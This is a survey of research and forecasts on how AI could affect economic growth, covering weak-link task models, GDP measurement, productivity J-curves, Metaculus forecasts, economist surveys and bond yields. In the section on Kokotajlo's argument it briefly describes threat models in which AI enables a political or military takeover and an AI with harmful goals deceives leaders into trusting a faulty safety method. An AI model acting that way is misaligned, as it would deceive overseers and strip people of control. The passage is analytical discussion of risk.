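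In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also single out the assumption about compute, but they worry that growth could be slower. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If spending on compute stayed constant and chips improved by 8 percent a year, Restrepo's formula would give growth of about 11 percent instead of 26.

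Better algorithms could make up for slower chips. Between 2014 and 2023, progress in algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. In Restrepo's model, algorithmic progress eventually ends because the compute needed for each task settles at some minimum. Thompson and colleagues agree that algorithms have theoretical limits. They add that if replacing people at many tasks stayed expensive, companies might stop buying more compute, and the economy would never approach Restrepo's limit.

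Three of their other objections concern the rest of the model:

- Growth may need rare minerals or other resources that neither compute nor labor can replace. Doubling compute and labor would then less than double output.
- People spend their money differently as they get richer, with more of it going to health care, education and entertainment. Restrepo's model leaves this out. It could slow growth if people insisted on human providers for these services.
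- Restrepo's result that workers as a group can't lose compares AGI with an economy that has no computers at all. It doesn't guarantee that workers would gain from here on, because computers already do a lot of today's work.

In discussing the definition of AGI, they doubt that compute could ever replace athletes, since people watch sports to see human effort. But they add that this may not matter for growth, because output can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough tasks to keep expanding it. If so, the economy could reach the growth rate of full automation while people still did some valuable work, and AGI, defined as the ability to do every task, might come later or never.

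### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole path to full automation with the task model they used to study past growth. A fixed share of output funds research, which produces ideas that raise the productivity of machines much more than that of people. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. The same automation applies to producing goods and doing research, because research uses ordinary output.

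They calibrate the model in two ways, both with σ = 0.3. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving relative to people as fast as they have in US private business since 1950. In the second, machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
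| Share of remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

In the slower calibration, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent. In the faster one, it is already about 2.4 times as high as that baseline by 2040.

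The dates in the second column come from a simulation that starts in 2020 with growth above 4 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030. US income per person has grown much more slowly than that since 2020. "Before 2060" therefore means less than 40 years after the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry did, a change that hasn't happened yet.

The numbers are also still changing. In slides Jones showed in May 2026, the faster path reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, up from almost 10 percent in the March draft. The slower path barely changed, rising from 2.5 to 2.6 percent. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the newer version sets σ at 0.2. That alone should slow growth, so other inputs must have changed.

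### When the loop becomes explosive

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a number, Φ. (Korinek and Suh use the same letter for the share of tasks that machines can do.) If output rises by 1 percent, research spending rises too, and the resulting ideas eventually raise output by another Φ percent. As with the loops in AI research, growth explodes if Φ is above 1.

The calculation takes four numbers. A 1 percent increase in research eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. One percent more ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive. It makes machines 4.13 percent more productive in the private-business calibration and 9.96 percent in the computer calibration. The gains from machines count with a weight of 0.57, which is capital's share of income divided by labor's. So

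- Private business: Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95
- Computers: Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) = 2.06

This test applies if machines keep taking over tasks but never do all of them, and the share left to people shrinks toward zero. In both calibrations, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, and eventually falls to 0.5 percent if people keep a fixed share of tasks forever.

When Φ is below 1, long-run growth depends on population growth, n:

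growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 percent a year, the eventual growth rate is 19 percent. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's standard, given that the calibration is meant to continue past trends. But the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075.

The 19 percent figure is sensitive to small changes in assumptions because Φ, at 0.95, is so close to 1. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find at a rate of 3. With the rate of 3.1 from Bloom and co-authors, Φ would be 0.92 and long-run growth about 12 percent. With the 2.86 that Korinek and colleagues use in their 2030 scenarios, Φ would be almost exactly 1, the threshold for an explosion. All three rates are equally defensible, so we can't really use the model to determine whether continuing past trends would eventually lead to an explosion. It is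 more useful for estimating how slowly growth would change in the meantime.

Weak links slow even the explosive case. A simplified version of the loop, with growth starting at 4.2 percent and Φ at 2.06, reaches infinity after about 22 years. The full simulation takes nearly twice as long because people remain essential until machines have taken over all their tasks.

### Why a few human tasks make no difference for 75 years

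Jones and Tonetti run each calibration with three endings. In one, machines eventually do every task. In another, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. The third is the in-between future. In the private-business calibration, growth is practically identical in all three for the next 75 years.

With full automation, growth explodes and all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. If 3 percent of tasks are left to people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent and all income goes to workers, because machines become so plentiful that they are nearly worthless. For 75 years, no one could tell from growth statistics which of these outcomes was coming.

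A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of private-business tasks in 2023 and people did the other 19 percent. The permanent tasks start to matter when people's share has shrunk to nearly 3 percent. Until then, machines have plenty of other tasks to take over, so it makes no difference whether they will be able to do the last few.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated per year | Years until only 3% of tasks are left |
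|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 108 |
| 4% (computers) | 45 |
| 10% | 18 |

Automation speeds up over time in the simulations, so the real waits would be shorter. But the table shows that the 75 years depend almost entirely on the pace of automation. At the computer industry's pace, whether any tasks stay human matters by the middle of the century, because it determines whether income explodes before 2060. If AI took over 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year, it would matter in less than two decades.

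The setup also partly explains the result. All three futures must match the same data from 1950 to 2023 and differ only in the last few tasks, so they were bound to look alike for some time. Jones and Tonetti might have found an earlier split if they had assumed that people would keep 10 percent of tasks instead of 3. With automation at 1.7 percent a year, only 10 percent of tasks would be left after 37 years.

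The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to move faster than Jones and Tonetti do. Their data show it moving slowly through a long tail of difficult tasks, but most of the data come from before AI systems could apply what they learned from one task to another. Bayesian Investor therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because capable robots would arrive around 2030. Jones agrees that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, and thinks this will delay the large gains. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. If robots could rewire a renovated building by the early 2030s, that would be good evidence that automation was moving faster than it had in the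 past, and the question of which tasks stay human would become urgent much sooner than 75 years from now.

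## What output per capita shows and what it hides

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, no one could tell from 75 years of growth statistics whether machines would eventually do every task. Whether or not they do, output per person can rise slowly while AI improves quickly, and fast growth can leave most people's incomes flat.

### How abundant goods lose weight

GDP uses prices to combine very different products, so a product counts for less as it gets cheaper. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) gives an example with two goods. An economy produces 3 units each of apples and brass, and both cost $1 a unit. Then someone finds a better way to make brass. A year later, the economy produces 15 units of brass at $0.10 a unit, while apple output and prices stay the same.

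| | At the old prices | At the new prices |
|---|---|---|
| Output before | $6.00 | $3.30 |
| Output after | $18.00 | $4.50 |
| Growth | 200% | 36% |

Brass production grows fivefold in both columns, but brass has little weight at the new prices. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and that it would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI.

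That conclusion is too strong for the United States. In 1996, BEA stopped using a single year's prices to measure growth. A 1995 article quoted in a comment on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gives the rapid fall in computer prices as one reason. BEA now calculates each year's growth at both the previous year's prices and the current year's, takes the geometric average, and links the annual results. For apples and brass, this gives √(3 × 1.36) = 2.02, so BEA would report that output had doubled. A sudden breakthrough in a large industry would therefore be obvious in the statistics.

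Later improvements are harder to see. In the earlier example of a hospital that needs both diagnosis and nursing, with σ at 0.5, suppose AI doubles the amount of diagnosis every year while nursing stays the same. The last column uses BEA's method.

| Year | Amount of diagnosis | Diagnosis as a share of spending | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 34% |
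| 2 | 4 | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 4% |

The low growth measured in year 5 is real, because more diagnosis does little for patients who can't get a nurse. But anyone who judged AI by these growth rates would think it had almost stopped improving.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real growth, which is the average growth of all goods weighted by spending, tracks well-being reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and people keep buying goods in the same proportions as they get richer. Neither is true. Suppose an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows by 1 percent a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth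 falls toward 1 percent. They have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well, yet measured GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the string quartet.

The same thing could happen after full automation if robots kept inventing products that were scarce at first. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, so readers spend their money on new books instead. In one of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but measured growth never changes. An economy could therefore have AGI, and vastly more of everything it makes today, without ever reaching Cotra's 20 percent, though Trammell also considers explosive measured growth entirely possible.

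GDP is still a good guide for many comparisons. Trammell accepts that higher GDP nearly always means greater prosperity, both across countries and across decades within one country. He objects to using GDP to compare possible futures with different technologies. Even for the past, the choice of measure matters. Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf find in *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity* that three common measures of economic activity grew at considerably different rates in the postwar United States.

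### Free services, household use and new products

If a household pays an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return, the $300 counts toward GDP. If a free AI model prepares the return instead, the household can spend the $300 on something else and the accountant can do other work, but the tax return no longer counts. GDP has always left out the work of home cooking in the same way, so a meal adds more to GDP when a restaurant cooks it. Korinek and colleagues leave household use of AI out of their 2030 scenarios for this reason.

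New products are hard to measure because they have no earlier price to compare with. Suppose a family would pay $1,000 a year for an AI tutor and gets one for $240. GDP includes the $240, but not the other $760 that the tutor is worth to them. The GDP-B project tries to measure such gains by asking people how much they would accept to give up a product. Trammell thinks perfect surveys of this kind would solve the usual problem with new products, but not the one with the string quartets.

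GDP also largely missed the benefits that radio, antibiotics and web search gave people. Such gaps would make AI look less important than earlier technologies only if GDP missed a larger share of AI's benefits. That is plausible for chatbots people use at home, but less so for AI that does paid work.

### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can fall when companies first adopt a technology and rise later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this to the investments in training, data and new ways of working that new technology requires, which national accounts measure poorly.

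Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of output a year. It assigns 10 of them to reorganize its data for AI, and output falls to $9 million. If the reorganized data is worth $1 million, the company is as productive as before, but its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The next year all 100 employees return to their usual work, and AI raises output to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, although the company produces only 10 percent more than at the start.

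The hidden investment can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed, once the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software is counted.

But some of the initial drop is a real loss. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. At first, TFP was 1.3 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of AI use. Using a method meant to isolate cause and effect, the researchers estimated a loss of about 44 percent, but this applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, not to typical users. Unfinished goods piled up, and plants bought robots and shed workers. At older plants, about half the loss came from abandoning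 management practices that had worked well. Early adopters that survived grew faster later on, on average, so manufacturing does seem to have a J-curve. But the surveys predate ChatGPT, and a language model may be much easier to install than an AI system for a production line.

Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the United States was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade, according to *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* (The Decoder), which also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks the economy may still be on the falling part of the productivity curve.

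One good year can't show whether the J-curve explanation is right, and TFP had still not risen sharply by September 2026. The explanation also fits any result a little too easily, because low productivity growth can always be read as a sign that companies are investing, and high growth as the result of that investment. Data on individual companies would provide a better test. If the explanation is right, companies that reorganized first should gain first, and their gains should continue after the reorganization ends.

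### Could AI pass a decisive threshold before GDP moves?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that growth is the wrong thing to watch, even if statisticians measure it perfectly. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Reaching that point may require different AI abilities than faster growth does, and a different amount of time to put them to use, so there is no particular reason for the two to happen at the same time.

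Kokotajlo gives several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but could still be the power behind a political faction.
- Changing the whole economy requires new factories and products, which may take longer than a political or military takeover.
- An AI with harmful goals might only need to persuade leaders that a faulty safety method works, which many respected people may already believe.
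- Rival governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying too heavily on this comparison.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects growth to accelerate before incredibly powerful AI arrives, because he thinks people will first put weaker but still very powerful AI to profitable use. He therefore expects world output to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano also expects AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy each generation before a substantially better one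 arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

There are also many more ways to make money with AI than to take control with it, which suggests that economic effects should appear first. Kokotajlo replies that one profitable product is not enough to change GDP. AI might have to automate 30 percent of human tasks to do that, and by then it might also be able to do the tasks that lead to a point of no return.

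Even steady growth in the use of AI could give little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI starts as such a small part of the economy that it has no major effect on GDP until late. Suppose AI-driven production is 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Total growth is about 3 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the third, 15 percent in the fifth and 24 percent in the sixth. These figures assume that AI's output keeps its price as it becomes plentiful. If the price fell, growth would rise less.

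Christiano's view would gain support if sales and productivity rose across many industries soon after each improvement in AI, and if growth in the leading economies reached 5 or 10 percent while AI still needed people for research, politics and war. Kokotajlo's view would gain support if AI became decisive in military planning or AI research while productivity elsewhere barely changed, or if developers kept their best systems for themselves and governments. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better signal than world GDP, and in a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* he says that GDP in the most advanced countries would be too.

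AI's abilities have improved quickly, but its effect on output has so far been small. METR's time horizons double every few months, while AI had probably raised US TFP by only about 0.3 percent by mid-2026. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that economic effects take time, but not his claim that political or military effects would take less time. Still, ordinary GDP growth is weak evidence that dangerous AI is far away.

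### Who counts in "per capita"

An AI system that does the work of a million people raises output per capita because it adds to output but not to population. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would judge an economy with AGI by how well it enables people and communities to flourish, and would treat GDP as only a partial signal. Ruan counts only human welfare for now, but would reconsider if there were credible evidence that AI systems were sentient. The proposal doesn't call for adding digital workers to the population in GDP statistics.

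Adding digital workers to the population count would change the results a lot. In the extreme 2030 scenario, output per person is about 32 percent higher than without AI. If AI did the work of 50 million people, and statisticians added 50 million digital workers to a US population of about 345 million, the gain would be only 16 percent. The number of digital workers would also be arbitrary, since the same chips can run one large model or thousands of small ones.

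Counting only people in the denominator makes more sense as long as AI produces things for them. If AI systems came to own property and buy things for their own purposes, some output would no longer benefit people, and output per person would overstate what they received.

### Who receives the additional output

Output per capita is an average, so it doesn't show what happens to a typical person. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios show how far the average could diverge from a typical person's experience by 2030.

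| Compared with the path without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Workers as a group earn less in the extreme scenario than in the substantial one, although the economy is much larger. In the extreme scenario, output per person is more than $30,000 higher than without AI, but labor income per person is only about $300 higher. Nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Their gain includes output that only replaces worn-out equipment, because GDP doesn't subtract depreciation. With 56 percent more capital and depreciation of 5 percent a year, replacing the additional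 capital as it wears out would take about $3.3 trillion of the $10.9 trillion gain in output.

Suppose ten people produce $100 in total. They share $60 in wages equally, and one of them owns all the capital and receives the other $40. Average income is $10, but nine of them have only $6 each. In the extreme scenario, average income rises to about $13.30, while those nine have $6.03 each. Real ownership is less concentrated, since many workers have pensions and savings, but median income could still lag far behind the average.

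The tiny change in total labor income depends on the assumption about how easily firms can get more capital. With the lowest value Korinek and colleagues try (ε = 1), their figures for GDP and the labor share imply labor income about 17 percent lower than without AI. With no limit on capital, it would be about 17 percent higher, though higher GDP doesn't guarantee higher wages in either case.

The gain in the extreme scenario is almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so the government could compensate them. Korinek and colleagues estimate that this would require transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, close to the current combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. Compensation would be harder if AI displaced many workers without making the automated work much more productive. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of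 the gain.

Korinek and colleagues use 60 percent as the current US labor share. In the substantial scenario, it drops by about 4 percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

### Britain's early industrialization

Output per person also rose faster than wages during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" in a 2009 article, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. According to Allen, British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then grew faster than output, rising by 123 percent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 percent.

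Historians disagree about how large the gap was. Allen's wage figures draw on Charles Feinstein's work, while Gregory Clark's estimates show faster wage growth. Nicholas Crafts argued in 2022 that labor's share of income changed little. In his account, wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but not against the prices of what they bought. If Crafts is right, the pause is a poor example of mechanization shifting income away from workers.

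His distinction could also matter for AI. If AI makes software and legal advice much cheaper while housing becomes more expensive, a worker's wage could keep pace with the average price of everything the economy produces and still buy less of what the worker needs. The 2030 scenarios can't show this because the model has only one final good.

The catch-up in wages after 1840 is the more hopeful part of the comparison, but it may not happen again. In Allen's explanation, high profits paid for more machinery, which eventually raised wages because it still needed workers. Korinek and Suh's bout-of-automation scenario has a similar recovery, after about six years at the low wage. But if machines could do every task, building more of them would no longer make workers scarce. Even if wages did recover, a pause as long as Britain's would last longer than most people's careers.

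## How far growth forecasts depend on the milestone they assume

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI to arrive before economic growth takes off. In *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, they predict when the world's annual output will first be 25 percent higher than in any earlier year. In July 2026, the central estimate of 69 forecasters was 3.35 years after AGI. The 25 percent threshold is the midpoint of Cotra's 20 to 30 percent range for transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives only when growth shows up in the statistics, this is a direct forecast that the interval from transformative AI to AGI will be about minus three years, meaning that AGI comes first.

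The forecasters are very unsure about the timing. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved a copy of the forecast on February 26, 2026, when the central estimate was 4.07 years after AGI. Forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that the growth would come at least 1.24 years before AGI, and another 25 percent chance that it would come more than 16.4 years after.

### Separate dates for AGI and transformative AI

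Metaculus users also forecast a date for each milestone. On that same day in February, they expected the first general AI system (AGI) in April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki, and transformative AI about seven years later, in May 2040.

These dates don't fit the other forecasts. Adding 4.07 years to April 2033 puts 25 percent growth in May 2037, three years before the AI that is supposed to make it possible. Metaculus users also forecast when world output will first exceed its earlier peak by 30 percent, and their central date was October 2059. Growth on the scale of transformative AI could therefore begin in 2037, 2040 or 2059, depending on the forecast.

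These forecasts come from different groups of people. About 1,800 gave a date for AGI, but only 169 gave one for transformative AI and 66 estimated the gap. The difference between the two median dates also may not match the median estimate of the gap. Someone who thinks there is a 45 percent chance that 30 percent growth will never happen has to give a very late median date for it, even if they expect it to follow AGI quickly if it happens at all.

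Metaculus's bar for AGI is also fairly low. A system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on exam and programming questions. AI could meet this standard and still be unable to nurse a patient or rewire a house, so a long wait between AGI and faster growth would not be surprising.

The date for transformative AI is especially shaky. On Metaculus, the central date for Aldred and Barnett's *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) moved from June 2037 to February 2044 in the four months to November 2025, although only nine more people had joined. The AGI date on Metaculus has moved too, from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 in late October.

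### Davidson's measure of the gap

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed measuring the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure doesn't involve growth. Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on growth. If cognitive work accounts for a third of costs and σ is 0.5, perfectly automating the first fifth of it raises output by 7 percent, and perfectly automating all of it raises output by 50 percent. Going from one to the other in three years would add about 12 percent a year to output, if companies adopted the technology immediately. Over ten years, it would add 3.4 percent a year.

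The starting point may already be close. In the 2030 scenarios, AI could affect about 14 percent of all tasks in mid-2026. Cognitive work makes up 62 percent of all tasks, so AI could affect about 23 percent of cognitive work. But this figure includes tasks where AI only helps a person, while Davidson counted only tasks that AI could take over.

Later work on research loops, including Davidson's own, suggests that automated AI research could shorten this gap, although limits on parallel work would weaken the effect. Even the end of Davidson's range is not AGI in the sense of AI that can do all tasks, because it leaves out physical work.

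### Growth in the years after AGI

In late October 2026, the central forecast on Metaculus was that the world economy will be growing by 7.41 percent a year five years after AGI. The middle half of the forecast ran from 3.38 to 11.6 percent, and only 35 people had contributed.

The 7.41 percent forecast is hard to reconcile with the forecast that growth of 25 percent will come about three years after AGI. The 7.41 percent may be an average over all five years. A single year of 25 percent growth and four years of 3 percent would average 7.1 percent, so both forecasts could be right if AGI caused a one-time jump. It is more likely that the two groups of forecasters disagree.

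The growth forecast has fallen as the expected date of AGI has moved closer. In June 2025, the central estimate on *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) was 9.45 percent, and forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of more than 23 percent. A lower forecast makes sense if an earlier AGI would have fewer chips to run on. Forecasters may also now expect a weaker kind of AGI. Metaculus plans to resolve the question on January 1, 2036, which leaves five full years only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. Forecasters should therefore predict growth after an AGI that arrives by then, which may differ from growth after a later one.

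Forecasts of output per person come from even fewer people. Eighteen forecasters on Metaculus expect world GDP per person to be $25,700 five years after AGI, and 17 expect $23,800 if digital humans are counted in the population. Together, the two figures imply only about 8 digital humans for every 100 biological ones. Another group expects 39.7 percent of the US population covered by employment statistics to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60 percent today. Many of these forecasters evidently don't expect AGI to lead to full automation within five years.

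Expectations are much higher over a longer horizon. In October 2025, 174 forecasters on the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) put the chance of at least one year of 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI at 58 percent. One year of fast growth at any point in 15 years is a much easier condition to meet than fast growth in year five, so this forecast need not conflict with the 7.41 percent figure.

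### What economists expect

Economists expect far less growth than this, even if AI becomes extremely capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or in AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. They forecast US growth first based on their overall expectations, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

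In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenario is close to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, but not to AGI defined as the ability to do every task. It describes only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly people would use it.

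| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist thus expects very capable AI to add only one percentage point to growth, even two decades after it arrives, leaving growth far below Cotra's 20 percent. Still, GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25 percent more than in the economists' overall forecast.

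Economists most often explained their forecasts by citing slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an aging population and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect slow growth in 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when companies would have had almost 20 years to adopt AI that was already as cheap as a person.

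The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Most of the disagreement among economists would therefore remain even if they all assumed the same milestone.

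The survey was unusually thorough, taking about eight hours on average, but the researchers contacted 4,866 experts and had only 121 in the final sample. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference, but it can't correct for any greater interest in AI, or greater distrust of it, among those who chose to answer.

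A poll by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked prominent economists whether adopting AI would substantially raise growth in real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The question didn't specify a milestone. Most were unsure how large the effect would be, according to Karger and colleagues. Daron Acemoglu commented that the applications needed for a substantial effect didn't exist yet. Chad Syverson expected substantial gains but thought early statistics would probably understate them. One economist could answer with today's chatbots in mind and another with AGI, and "substantial" could mean half a percentage point or ten, so the poll is of little use for comparing the two milestones.

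### A bet on explosive growth

In August 2026, five people agreed to bet on whether US output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At these odds, both sides would break even on average if the chance of fast growth were 20 percent.

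The terms rule out several kinds of accidental wins. Output per person has to be 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

The terms do not mention AGI, and the fast-growth side could win without it. In the extreme 2030 scenario, AI does only 30 percent of the economy's tasks, but output grows by just under 17 percent in a year, or about 16 percent per person, which is just enough to win. The two sides could also agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about how quickly people would put it to use.

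Only five people chose the 20 percent figure, so it is not a market forecast. It is also an imperfect measure of their beliefs, because an extra $100,000 may be worth less to someone in an economy that has just grown by 15 percent. People might therefore want better odds than their beliefs alone would justify before betting on fast growth.

### What interest rates imply

Bond markets involve far more money. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. Both groups would lend less and borrow more, which would push rates up. In the standard model,

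real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × growth of consumption

where γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. Long-term real rates were low, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

A worked example shows how much this evidence can rule out. If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1, there is no risk of extinction, and consumption normally grows by 2 percent a year, the real rate on a 30-year bond is 3 percent. Now suppose investors think growth might jump to 20 percent after 20 years.

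| Chance that growth jumps to 20% after 20 years | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

Real rates on 30-year US government bonds stayed below 3 percent from 2023 to 2025. This is strong evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence against them giving it a 10 percent chance, which would raise the rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Changes in government borrowing can easily have a larger effect.

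Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields fell on average. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth, yields should have risen. But that prediction assumes everyone would share in the growth. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push yields down even if they also expected the economy to boom.

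Interest rates also can't show when investors expect AGI, because the formula includes growth and the risk of extinction but not what machines can do. If AGI arrived while computing power was scarce and consumption kept growing by 2 percent, there would be no reason for rates to change unless people also thought AGI was dangerous. Low rates are therefore evidence against transformative growth, but they are evidence against AGI only if AGI would quickly cause such growth or put people's lives at risk.

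### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of what AGI would add to growth. The RAND study compares two versions of an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps human researchers but never works independently. In Agent World, AI agents can also replace any worker or researcher, which Sytsma treats as a version of AGI.

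Output in both worlds is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × N)^0.65

where K is ordinary capital, A is technology and N is the effective number of workers. In Tool World, N includes only people. In Agent World,

N = human workers + ω × AI agents

AI agents = χ × computing capital

ω is the number of people one agent can replace, and χ is the number of agents one unit of computing capital can run. Agents also do research, which makes A grow faster.

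Sytsma acknowledges that many of these numbers are guesses and therefore runs the model 1,000 times with different values. Across these runs, an agent replaces between 1 and 10 workers, and the economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on computing capital. The value of χ varies by a factor of 1,000 and affects the results more than any other input.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
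|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World and ends up about 3.6 times as large. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of this gap. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World by 2045. In 2 percent of runs, Agent World is slightly smaller than Tool World because the agents are too few and too inefficient.

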